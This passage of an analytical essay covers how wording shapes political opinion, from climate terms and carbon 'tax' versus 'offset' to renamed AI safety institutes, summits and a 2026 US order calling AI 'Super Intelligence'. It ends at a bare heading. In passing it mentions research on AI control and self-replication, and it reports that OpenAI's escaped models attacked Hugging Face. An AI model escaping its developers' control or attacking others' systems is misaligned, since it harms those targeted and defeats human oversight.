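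It is also unclear how many conservatives took the advice. The Bush administration preferred "climate change", according to *Americans care deeply about 'global warming'*, a 2014 news article. But by 2010 conservative think tanks mostly used "global warming". *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz, 2011) counted the pages containing each term on the websites of 26 think tanks. "Global warming" was more common on 9 of the 12 conservative sites, and "climate change" on 10 of the 14 liberal ones. Schuldt and colleagues suggest that conservatives had found "global warming" easier to discredit. The counts may include pages that only quote someone else's use of a term, but Trump's tweets followed the same pattern.

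Luntz later advised supporters of climate legislation. Mother Jones' *The First Rule of Fighting Climate Change* describes a report in which he told them to talk about jobs, health and dependence on foreign oil. His polling had found that addressing climate change was the least important reason both Democrats and Republicans gave for backing a limit on emissions. In later Senate testimony, he begged senators to use language that "motivates the American people to action".

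### Avoiding and deleting the words

Officials in President Obama's first term avoided both "global warming" and "climate change" because they expected either term to provoke Republicans. They spoke instead of "clean energy" and "green jobs". Republicans once had a strategic reason to prefer "climate change", but in the 2020s some of them began removing the term from official documents.

In May 2024 Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida signed a law that removed most references to climate change from the state's energy statutes, banned offshore wind turbines and loosened rules for natural gas pipelines. In January 2025 the US Department of Agriculture told staff to take down web pages about climate change. Farmers and environmental groups sued, partly because the pages had helped farmers find loans and plan for bad weather, and in May the department agreed to restore them. That summer the federal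 website that hosted the national climate assessments went offline.

Deleting a page can do harm even if it persuades nobody, because farmers can no longer find the advice they need. But these deletions are poor evidence that the words themselves influenced policy. The administration was also withdrawing from the Paris climate agreement and cutting climate programs, and it could have done both without deleting any pages.

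### The experiments

In spring 2009, Schuldt and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,267 members of an American online panel. Half read that the world's temperature may have been "going up" over the past century, "a phenomenon sometimes called 'global warming'". The other half read the same statement with "changing" and "climate change" instead. Everyone then chose one of seven answers, from "definitely has not been happening" to "definitely has been happening". Among Republicans, 44.0 percent leaned toward believing in global warming and 60.2 percent toward believing in climate change. Among Democrats, the figures were 86.9 and 86.4 percent. The gap between the parties was therefore 42.9 points for "global warming" and 26.2 points for "climate change".

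The two groups had read different claims as well as different names. The Psychologist's *Researchers once found that people believe in "climate change"* (2020) points out that someone could accept that temperatures rise in some decades and fall in others, but deny that they have gone up overall. That person would count as believing only in "climate change". In October 2016 Schuldt and two colleagues removed this problem by asking 1,461 adults whether they believed that global warming, or climate change, "is really happening". Republicans were still more likely to believe in climate change than in global warming, but the difference was smaller.

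| Survey | Republicans who believed in "global warming" | Republicans who believed in "climate change" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2009 | 44.0% | 60.2% | 16.2 points |
| August–September 2012 | 46.2% | 59.1% | 12.9 points |
| October 2016 | 65.5% | 74.4% | 8.9 points |

The difference later seems to have disappeared. *"Global warming" versus "Climate change"* (Soutter and Mottus, 2020) repeated the 2009 procedure with 5,717 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. It found that 88.0 percent of those asked about "global warming" believed in it, as did 88.8 percent of those asked about "climate change". If the two groups were about equal in size, a true difference of more than about 2.5 points is unlikely. Conservatives in all three countries reported less belief than liberals, whichever term they read. *Shifting views on "global warming" and "climate change" in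 the United States* (2020) also found no effect on belief, although people still attributed "climate change" to natural causes more than they did "global warming".

The evidence is weak for Luntz's prediction that "climate change" would frighten people less than "global warming". *Questionnaire design effects in climate change surveys* (Schuldt, Roh and Schwarz, 2015) describes a study by Villar and Krosnick (2011), who asked more than 3,000 Americans how serious the problem would be if nobody did anything about it. The sample as a whole rated the problem equally serious under either name. Republicans rated "climate change" slightly more serious, the reverse of what Luntz intended, and Democrats rated "global warming" slightly more serious. Villar and Krosnick also asked more than 30,000 Europeans to pick the most serious problem from a list of world problems. When the list said "climate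 change", 63.5 percent picked it, compared with 62.3 percent when it said "global warming".

*Global Warming vs Climate Change* (2014), a national experiment by the Center for Climate Change Communication, is more favorable to Luntz. It found that "global warming" was associated with stronger feelings and more support for action than "climate change". But a Gallup experiment that April found that the choice of term made almost no difference to how serious a problem Americans of either party considered the issue.

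### Why the results differ

"Global warming" implies rising temperatures, so a snowstorm seems to contradict it, while "climate change" fits any weather. Schuldt and colleagues cite a 2004 Drudge Report headline about Al Gore coming to warn of global warming on New York City's coldest day in decades. The names also suggest different causes. When Whitmarsh surveyed 589 people in the south of England, 16.3 percent of those asked about global warming mentioned pollution, compared with 6.9 percent of those asked about climate change. A conservative who doubts that humans are responsible may therefore be more willing to agree that "climate change" exists than that "global warming" does.

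This explanation works for questions about whether the problem exists but less well for questions about how serious it is. Someone can accept that the climate changes and still think it hardly matters. Most of the clear effects concern existence, and most of the null results on seriousness do not contradict them.

Party association is another possible explanation for the effect, and might also account for its decline. In Lab Manager's *Climate Change Label Leads to Climate Science Acceptance*, Schuldt suggests that a conservative who tells a pollster that warming isn't happening may be expressing opposition to regulation rather than a view of the temperature record. If "global warming" was the more partisan name in 2009 and "climate change" had become just as partisan by 2020, Republicans would by then have had equal reason to reject both. The Psychologist similarly suggests that people hold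 their opinions more firmly once an issue becomes political, so small changes of wording matter less. But the issue was already highly partisan in 2016, when the name still mattered. Belief was also far more common in the 2020 samples, so there were fewer doubters for a milder name to persuade.

Some features of a survey question affect answers more than the choice of name does. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Do Most Americans Believe in Human-Caused Climate Change?* compared eight question formats and found that the share of Republicans who accepted human-caused climate change ranged from 29 to 61 percent. The highest figure came from a format that included explanatory text and offered no "don't know" option. Question order also matters. In the 2012 survey, the term "global warming" lowered Republicans' support for limiting emissions only when the question about limits came directly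 after the one about whether warming exists. The effect disappeared when a question about scientists' views came in between. An effect that one intervening question can remove is unlikely to last through months of debate over a bill.

### "Crisis", "emergency" and "justice"

People who wanted action grew frustrated with both names, and some adopted stronger ones. In 2019 the *Guardian* changed its style guide to favor "climate emergency" or "climate crisis" because it considered "climate change" too passive and gentle.

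In *Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra (2024) randomly assigned 5,137 Americans to questions using one of five terms. According to Canada's National Observer (2024), about 70 percent were concerned about "climate change" or "global warming", 65 percent about a "climate crisis" or "climate emergency", and 48 percent about "climate justice". The stronger terms did not make the problem seem more urgent. Differences were smaller on questions about supporting climate policies and eating less red meat, though "climate justice" again scored lowest.

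Bruine de Bruin and colleagues recommend familiar terms because participants who did not know a term were generally less likely to express concern. However, the experiment did not assign familiarity, and people who have never heard of "climate emergency" may already care less about the subject. It is also odd to ask people whether "justice" concerns them, since justice is a remedy and the other terms describe a danger.

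*Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (2024) tested names including "global heating", "carbon pollution" and "greenhouse gases" on 6,132 people in two experiments, the first of which covered 63 countries. About three-quarters of participants in the first experiment were willing to act, whichever name they read. The second experiment, with Americans only, added "global boiling" and found no effect of the name on willingness to act, concern or support for policies such as carbon taxes. People may overstate their willingness to act when a researcher asks, but that would inflate the answers under every name equally.

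### "Tax" or "offset"

A label may matter more when it describes the policy instead of the problem, because people pay for the policy. *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?* (Hardisty, Johnson and Weber, 2010) reports experiments in which 898 Americans chose between otherwise identical products, one of which included a charge for its carbon emissions. One example was a return flight from New York to Los Angeles for $345, or $352 with the charge (Pacific Standard, *A Tax By Any Other Name Gains Wider Support*). Participants first read a one-page explanation that differed only in its last sentence, which called the charge either a "tax" or an "offset". When it was called an "offset", between 50 and 60 percent of each group of Democrats, Republicans and Independents supported it. Calling it a "tax" reduced support among Republicans and Independents but made no difference among Democrats.

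Hardisty and colleagues attribute this to the order in which people think of arguments. A Republican who reads "tax" thinks of objections first, and then thinks of fewer reasons in favor. To test the idea, they told participants which side to consider first. According to BPS Research Digest's *How framing affects our thought processes* (2010), the "tax" label no longer repelled Republicans who followed the instruction. But 54 percent of Republicans did not follow it, and those who did may already have disliked taxes less.

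The study is more relevant to policy than the experiments on names for the problem, but it does not show that renaming a tax would get it through a legislature. Participants chose alone, and no opponent told them that an offset was a tax in disguise. Villar and Krosnick also found that describing the cost of climate legislation as "higher taxes" instead of "higher prices" did not reduce support for it. *A carbon price by another name may seem sweeter* (Hardisty, Beall and colleagues, 2019) found that consumers preferred "upstream offsets" to "downstream taxes", but the two differ in where the charge falls as well as in name.

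In 2016 about 59 percent of voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax. Two years later about 57 percent rejected a carbon "fee". The two measures would have spent the money differently, and oil companies spent about $30 million fighting the fee, so the results don't rule out a small benefit from the new word. In February 2024 Canada's government renamed its carbon payments to households the "Canada Carbon Rebate". The opposition kept campaigning to "axe the tax", and in 2025 a new prime minister from the governing party ended the consumer carbon charge.

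### How much of the divide the words explain

In the 2016 experiment, the gap between the parties was 28.9 points when the question said "global warming" and 19.9 when it said "climate change", so the wording accounted for roughly a third of the gap on that question that year. By 2020, the wording seemed to account for none of the gap.

The choice of term explains even less of how the partisan gap grew. For years, Gallup asked Americans whether the effects of "global warming" had already begun. In 1997, 52 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans said yes. By 2016, 75 percent of Democrats and 41 percent of Republicans did, so the gap had grown from 4 points to 34 even though the question still used the same term. Belief in "climate change" did not stay bipartisan either, as it should have if the gap had grown only because "global warming" became a more partisan term. *A Cooling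 Climate for Change* (2013) found similar divisions between the parties on air pollution and the loss of tropical rainforests, which no strategist had proposed renaming.

The order of events is also evidence against the memo's influence on policy. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President Bush rejected one such treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, in March 2001. Luntz was offering words for a position the Republican Party had already taken, largely because of the expected cost. Companies that produced or burned fossil fuels had been paying for campaigns against the treaty since the 1990s.

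Messages from political leaders fit the timing better. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula reported in 2021 that American news coverage of climate change carried more signals from Democratic politicians than from Republican ones, and that Republican voters grew more skeptical after such signals increased. Their evidence suggests that Republicans may have reacted against Al Gore more than they followed Luntz. Leaders need words to send such signals, so the two causes are not fully separate, but a politician who calls the problem a "hoax" tells supporters what to think of it whichever name is used.

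### Comparison with AI

AI has become partisan much faster than climate change did. Nine years after Hansen's testimony, the parties were still only 4 points apart on whether warming had begun. Warnings of extinction by AI reached a wide audience in 2023, and by September 2026 the parties were 22 points apart on whether AI was developing too fast. The comparison is inexact, since one question is about a physical fact and the other is about the right speed for a technology. The climate dispute may partly explain the speed, since Trump's comparison with the "Global Warming Scam" drew on an attitude that had taken his party decades to form.

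The science of climate change is far more settled than the science of AI risk. Almost all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, and thermometers have recorded the warming. AI researchers disagree widely about the chance that AI will escape human control, and no instrument can measure that chance. A Republican who doubts that AI could cause extinction is therefore not rejecting a measurement in the way that someone who denies the planet has warmed is. But stronger evidence about AI might not end the political dispute, because experiments on climate opinion show that party identity can weaken the effect of telling people that scientists agree.

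The experiments on cold weather and "warming" also suggest which AI terms are vulnerable. "Doom" and "extinction" refer to an event, and each year without one will look to some people like evidence against the warning, much as a snowstorm looks like evidence against global warming. That inference is mistaken, because a risk can be real in a year when nothing happens. The term "AI safety" contains no forecast that a quiet year could seem to contradict. Opponents attacked it anyway, for its associations with censorship and effective altruism, so party cues can still affect how people respond to a term that makes no forecast.

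Exxon's own scientists forecast global warming accurately in the late 1970s and early 1980s, but the company later told the public that the science was too uncertain to justify action. The heads of leading AI companies, by contrast, have themselves warned that AI could cause human extinction. Climate scientists lacked such support from industry leaders, but it also makes the warnings about AI easier to dismiss as advertising or as an attempt to use regulation to keep out competitors. A company's public position also doesn't reveal how its lobbyists will behave. ExxonMobil endorsed a carbon tax in 2009, and in 2021 an undercover reporter recorded one of its lobbyists describing that support as a talking point.

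Economic interests are also more divided over AI than they were over climate change. Money from the AI industry has gone to election campaigns on both sides of the debate over regulation. The fossil fuel industry had disagreements too, and BP left the main business coalition against climate regulation in the late 1990s, but no large oil company financed candidates who promised to regulate the industry.

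Republicans and Democrats were already divided on climate when researchers first tested the names. In 2009, 57 percent of Republicans and 17 percent of Democrats told Pew that there was no solid evidence of warming. The experiments therefore cannot show how "global warming" would have affected opinion in 1988, when George H. W. Bush, as the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect. Opinion on AI is less fixed on some questions and less divided on others. For example, support for keeping AI under human control is similar in both parties. A label might have more influence on people who have not yet made up their minds, but the climate experiments began too late to show whether an early change of name can prevent a partisan divide.

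## How governments renamed institutes, summits and AI itself

Governments have repeatedly renamed AI bodies without waiting for evidence of what effect a name has. Between February 2025 and October 2026, Britain renamed its AI institute once and the United States renamed its own twice. The international network of such institutes dropped "safety" from its name, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

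| What governments renamed | Earlier name | Later name | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | February 2025 |
| US institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 |
| US institute, again | CAISI | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | By October 2026 |
| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | December 2025 |
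| Summits | AI Safety Summit (2023) | AI Seoul Summit, AI Action Summit, AI Impact Summit | 2024–2026 |
| The technology, in US federal documents | Artificial intelligence | Super Intelligence | September 2026 |

A charitable interpretation of these changes is that officials gave a threatened program a name its opponents would accept, while the scientists continued the same work. A harsher one is that the new names let officials drop subjects they no longer wanted to fund, such as bias. Telling these apart requires comparing what each body did, spent and published under each name. Dates also matter, because if a subject disappeared three months before the name changed, the new name was not the cause.

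### Safety, security and *ānquán*

Safety usually concerns accidents, while security concerns people who mean harm, and the two aims can conflict. A fire door that anyone can open from inside helps people escape, but an accomplice can also use it to let in a burglar. An AI company that lets outside researchers examine a model closely may learn of faults it had missed, but each extra person with access gives a thief another way to steal the model.

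Advanced AI does not fit neatly into either category. When OpenAI's escaped models attacked Hugging Face, the incident was both an accident at OpenAI and an intrusion at Hugging Face. An institute that studied only malicious people would have missed the cause.

Chinese speakers mostly don't have to choose between "safety" and "security", because the ordinary word *ānquán* covers both. A translator can therefore use the same Chinese name for the British institute before and after its renaming. In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published a framework for governing AI *ānquán*, with "AI Safety" in its English title. It deals with data leaks and unlawful content as well as the possibility that AI escapes human control. An English reader might conclude from "safety" that Beijing shares the worries of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, or, if the title had said "security", that the framework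 was a plan for censorship and cyberdefense, and either conclusion would be partly right.

Chinese specialists can distinguish safety from security. In nuclear policy, they call the prevention of accidents *hé ānquán* and protection against theft and sabotage *hé ānbǎo*. But because *ānquán* on its own can mean either, a Chinese official can sign a declaration on "AI safety", as one did at Bletchley, without settling which kind of danger it concerns.

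### The British institute

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also said, without offering evidence, that the change matched what the public expected of such a body.

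The letter also narrowed the institute's work, which would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Kyle left those issues to other programs in his department. One was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which had opened in 2023 with up to £400,000 in funding, whereas the government had put £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute. Kyle also mentioned the department's work on AI assurance, or checking that organizations adopt AI responsibly. So the government was still working on bias, but had moved it to programs with far less money and prestige.

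The institute gave up little work when it was renamed, because it had never done much on bias. It had listed discrimination among its concerns, and in early 2024 it described a test in which a language model suggested different careers to teenagers from richer and poorer families. But most of its published tests concerned cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and models that act on their own. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said at the time of the renaming that the institute had focused on security from the start.

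Kyle also created a team at the institute to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and he told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". A few weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a powerful model that anyone could download.

The institute's research on loss of control continued after the name change. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves", and wrote that the government could not safely ignore them. In April 2025 the institute published tests of whether models can copy themselves to other computers. It also studied AI control, or ways to use a model safely even if the model is trying to get around its supervisors. In July it opened the Alignment Project, a grant program for alignment research on a scale it had not offered while "safety" was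 in its name. The program began with about £15 million from governments, companies and foundations and had grown to £27 million by February 2026.

The institute also continued some research on society, though someone who had read only Kyle's letter might have expected it to stop studying AI's effects on democracy. In December 2025 the journal *Science* published an experiment by the institute's researchers and academic colleagues in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed politics with language models. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

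The critics had different complaints. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had asked for an "expansive" definition of safety in 2023, was alarmed that the government had explicitly excluded bias. The AI Now Institute, a New York research organization critical of large technology companies, disagrees more deeply with officials about what counts as a security risk. In 2024, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of AI Now, together with Meredith Whittaker, argued that governments' preoccupation with hypothetical chemical and biological weapons drew attention away from the AI that armed forces already used for surveillance and targeting. Commercial models in such systems may expose personal data and give an enemy a way to attack the systems.

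On this view, "security" should have given the institute a wider remit than it received. The examples Kyle used to explain the name all concern what criminals and hostile states might do with AI. An army also creates a security problem for itself when it relies on a model its enemies can manipulate.

### The American institute

The American institute dropped some subjects from its work before its name changed. It was part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and worked with a consortium of outside researchers. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent those researchers a new cooperative agreement, which no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it wanted from them. In the earlier agreement, NIST had encouraged work on the problem of models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth. In the new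 one, it asked partners to reduce "ideological bias" and no longer mentioned tools for labeling synthetic content or tracing its origin.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed the name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. His reason was that censorship and regulation had been "used under the guise of national security" for far too long. Yet most of the tasks he gave the center concerned national security, including testing models for dangerous abilities in cyberattack, biology and chemistry, and looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems. The institute had begun moving in this direction under President Biden. In November 2024, it set up a task force with the Pentagon and other departments to test models for national-security risks.

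The center's work again covered political bias, now treated as a fault of foreign products. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in the autumn of 2025, it measured their skill, how easily an attacker could hijack them, and how often they repeated misleading claims favored by the Chinese Communist Party. It compared the results with those of American models. A researcher in AI ethics would recognize the general question of whose opinions a model passes on to its users.

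The word "security" remained acceptable in Washington. In June 2026 Trump signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

The center's budget hardly changed when it was renamed. Congress provided $10 million for the institute in 2024, and the center still received $10 million a year in late 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. That is about an eighth of the British institute's budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director for the center and fired that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In August members of Congress started asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

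All this happened while the center was called CAISI, a name that opponents of "AI safety" had no reason to object to. That autumn, the government gave it the longer name, which includes "Super Intelligence". Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report on October 12 that three senior officials from the center would answer to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the center, so the shift toward White House control also began under the previous name.

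Critics of the move told the AP that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. According to Reuters, the center still evaluates advanced models and has a role in the administration's plans for testing them before release. The AP's headline called it "the US center for AI safety" a year and a half after Lutnick had removed "safety" from its name.

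### Did the new names protect the work?

The American institute's survival is the best argument for this view. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Within weeks, the institute's first director had left and Vance had dismissed AI safety in Paris. The administration renamed the institute and its testing continued, although it had been reasonable to expect closure.

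However, the institute had powerful supporters under its old name, the "AI Safety Institute". In October 2024, more than 60 companies and other organizations had asked Congress to make it permanent. The administration also wanted to know how good Chinese models were and needed somebody to test them. For these reasons, it might have kept the institute under the old name. The British institute was at even less risk, because the government that renamed it had no evident wish to close it. Its new name may have done more to protect relations with Washington than to protect research.

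The claim that renaming dropped whole subjects is true of bias in both countries, but not of loss of control, cyberattacks or biological weapons. Even for bias, it is doubtful that the new name was the cause. NIST rewrote its agreement three months before Lutnick announced the name, which suggests that the change of government was the cause. Kyle announced the name and the narrower remit together, so the dates cannot separate them, but he could have removed a subject without renaming the institute. In both countries, the new name is better seen as a way of announcing the decision. It can still affect people, since a researcher who studies discrimination may conclude from it that they shouldn't apply.

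The names are also a poor guide to secrecy. The American center for "standards and innovation" stopped publishing, while the British "security" institute, which might be expected to publish less, released a long report on trends in advanced AI ten months after its renaming.

### A network that no longer mentions safety

Nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. The name became awkward once Britain and the United States no longer had institutes by that name. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They said the new name better described their technical work, and it did fit the joint tests they had already run on language models in several languages and on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

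The network's new name describes methods but not their purpose, so it covers testing a model's ability to play poker as much as its ability to help someone make nerve gas. Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea still had AI safety institutes at that time, so their governments evidently still accepted the word "safety". The vaguer title let those four institutes keep their names and let the American center take part without endorsing a term its government had rejected. It is less clear whether the Americans would otherwise have left, because they had stayed in the network under the old title for most of 2025.

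### From "Safety" to "Impact"

The summits also dropped the word "safety", but their subject matter broadened while that of the institutes narrowed. Britain called the 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit. South Korea held the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

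Each host picked a name that suited its aims. President Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of AI investment in France, while India wanted to show what AI could do for poorer countries. The French government had announced the Paris summit's name before Trump won the 2024 election, so the name was not a response to the election or to Vance's speech.

Safety was the whole subject at Bletchley but only part of the agenda at the later summits. In Paris it came under "trust in AI", one of five themes, and in Delhi under "safe and trusted AI", one of seven. The hosts gave the time instead to jobs, public-interest projects and wider access to computing power. The institutes kept working on catastrophic risks and dropped bias, while the summits spent less time on catastrophe and more on inequality. Both stopped using the word "safety", so its loss is not enough to tell which subjects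 a government has lost interest in.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. About 60 countries signed in Paris, but Britain stayed out because it found the text too vague on global governance and national security. More than 80 countries and organizations endorsed the Delhi declaration, this time including both Britain and the United States. The gentler word "impact" in the summit's name may not explain the wider support. The declaration was not binding, and the American delegation said in Delhi that it rejected global governance of AI, so the United States gave up nothing by signing.

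Some of the safety work continued after the summits dropped "safety" from their name. In Seoul, 16 companies promised that before the Paris summit they would publish their plans for handling severe risks, and many did. The International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, kept its name, and its second edition came out shortly before the Delhi summit.

### The order of September 29, 2026

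In September 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to call AI "super intelligence". He had proposed the name to the UN General Assembly, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and "super" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. The order mentions no other consultation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

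Trump signed the order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), on September 29, about a week after the UN speech. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a page that tracks the change, quotes the order's central clause, which requires the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of the old terms and says it "will not acknowledge the usage" of those terms "in any applicable setting". The clause covers letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the order applies only as far as the law permits and leaves existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants unchanged.

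The order's reasons, quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), are that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first used the term "artificial intelligence", and that they amplify human ingenuity as well as imitating it. The historical claim is doubtful, because present systems have achieved only part of what the researchers who introduced the term had in mind. In their 1955 proposal for a summer workshop, the computer scientist John McCarthy and his colleagues conjectured that a machine could be made to simulate every feature of intelligence.

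For now, the order uses an existing statute's definition of artificial intelligence to define "Super Intelligence". That definition covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. It includes the most advanced models, but also software that recommends films or forecasts electricity demand, which falls far short of superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. A week earlier, Croxton (2026) had pointed out in *Super Intelligence*, an explainer for Defense One, that Trump was taking over an existing term of art.

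The order is close to an ideal test of a name's effect, because it changed what the government calls a technology without changing which systems the law covers or what any agency must do about them. But Trump took several other actions in the same days, which makes the effect of the name harder to isolate.

### The industry accord and the "Super Intelligence Force"

The White House presented the order alongside an agreement with technology companies. Trump posted pages with his signature and those of six industry leaders: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Stanciuc describes these as pages of the order. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that the executives signed a separate accord. This is more plausible, because an executive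 order needs only the president's signature.

The difference matters for judging whether the industry endorsed the new name. Amodei had called for a slowdown earlier that month, and signing a promise about safety would not commit him to calling his company's products superintelligent. The AP describes the accord as a voluntary safety pact in which Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". By early November the administration had not explained how it would check compliance. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

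On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). He put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of research and the head of the federal personnel office. Trump also referred to a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" in the announcement, but Inside the Suits could not find its text on the White House website the following evening. The force has since issued guidance to companies on AI compliance. Nobody could have separated any effect the name had on public confidence in the government's handling of AI that autumn from the effects of the accord or the new force.

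### How agencies complied

Some agencies changed their websites at once. The day after Trump signed the order, NIST updated the artificial intelligence page it had maintained since 2017, which is now titled *Super intelligence*. The National Science Foundation calls itself a major funder of "SI research" on its own page, *Super Intelligence*. In *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, Dinner (2026) used internal documents and recordings of meetings to show that senior NASA officials pushed staff to speed up the changes to the agency's communications and digital systems. Some employees were concerned.

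The White House was slower than NIST. On October 2, the federal site AI.gov used "AI" 45 times and did not use "Super Intelligence". By October 29, the site was titled "SI.gov" and no longer used "AI", although the White House home page menu still had one link to "AI.Gov". Two months after the order, Giella still found both terms in use. A State Department web page described one of the department's programs as an effort on "Super Intelligence" at the top and used "AI" four times further down. The Energy Department announced awards for "Super Intelligence" science, but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their titles.

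The order set no date for the switch, so these lapses do not show defiance. But Trump has treated the old term as a sign of disloyalty. He called people who still use it "the enemy", and on October 27 he promised to ban it "in short order". Some business leaders adopted the new name voluntarily. Michael Dell used it to advertise his company's equipment, and Musk wrote "Super Intelligence (fka AI)", where "fka" means "formerly known as".

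The White House has also applied the new name to earlier policies. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), refers to the Biden administration's "SI policies", a phrase Biden's officials never used. The official site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, lists a July 2025 action on exporting American technology as "The American SI Stack". The original order concerned the "AI technology stack", so someone who searches for the new name will not find it. This inconveniences historians and creates a more practical problem for companies that have to work out which rules apply to them.

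In *AI by any other name*, an analysis for privacy professionals, the lawyer Dickey expects companies to need two vocabularies, because federal agencies will send them documents about SI while state laws, contracts and suppliers' questionnaires continue to refer to AI. The day after Trump's order, California Governor Gavin Newsom directed state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it.

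### The deadline for a legal definition

The order could still lead to a change in the law, because it gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to submit proposed legislation that defines "Super Intelligence". In it, he must also consider whether Congress should change existing references to artificial intelligence in federal statutes. Wiley's lawyers expect this to involve the laws behind NIST's standards work and federal research programs.

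Kratsios had until November 28, 2026, to send the draft to Trump. Trump does not have to publish it, so the public cannot tell from the order alone whether Kratsios met the deadline. The last update from Inside the Suits, on November 8, still listed the draft as due. At the start of December, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed that starting the following year Congress would not use "SI" for artificial intelligence in general.

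Kratsios has two obvious options. He could propose that Congress write the order's definition into law, which would change the wording of many statutes but not what they cover. Or he could define "Super Intelligence" by what a system can do, which would bring the term closer to its older meaning. But then much of what agencies now call SI would no longer qualify, and the government would again need a name for ordinary AI.

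### What "ban superintelligence" means now

The new name makes it harder to discuss proposals to ban superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Senator Bernie Sanders, whose bill on the subject dates from September 2026, repeated the call for a ban in early December. Both use the word to mean machines that far surpass human beings. Under the federal definition, however, a ban on "Super Intelligence" would also stop a bank from using software to detect stolen credit cards.

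An opponent can therefore make the proposal sound absurd while using the government's official vocabulary. Researchers write "superintelligence" as one word and the order uses two capitalized words, but listeners can't hear the difference. A supporter giving a two-minute interview has to spend the first minute explaining that the ban would not apply to spam filters. Familiarity may harm the cause more than confusion does. If children enter a Presidential SI Challenge at school and nothing terrible happens, some parents will conclude that superintelligence has arrived and is harmless.

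The name could also work against the administration. "Artificial" sounded fake to Trump, but it is a calmer word than "super". On December 4 he defended the new term, then said "Sometimes it might be too super" and "we have to be a little bit careful with that". People uneasy about a machine called superintelligent may become uneasy about products they previously thought of as office software. No published experiment has compared the two names since the order, so it is unknown which effect is larger. Trump's stated reasons concern the word "artificial" and are not evidence that he chose "super" to weaken the case for a ban.

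Legislators can avoid most of the confusion by defining their terms. If a bill lists the abilities that a forbidden system would have, a court will apply that list regardless of the bill's title. A general definition of "Super Intelligence" in federal law would pose a greater risk, because lawyers might read it into a separate statute that used "superintelligence" without defining it. Lieu would reserve "SI" for a frontier model that has reached, or is close to, "the high bar of super intelligence". If Congress does as he expects while the order remains in force, the legislature and the executive will use "SI" for different systems.

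## When a word decides what research is funded

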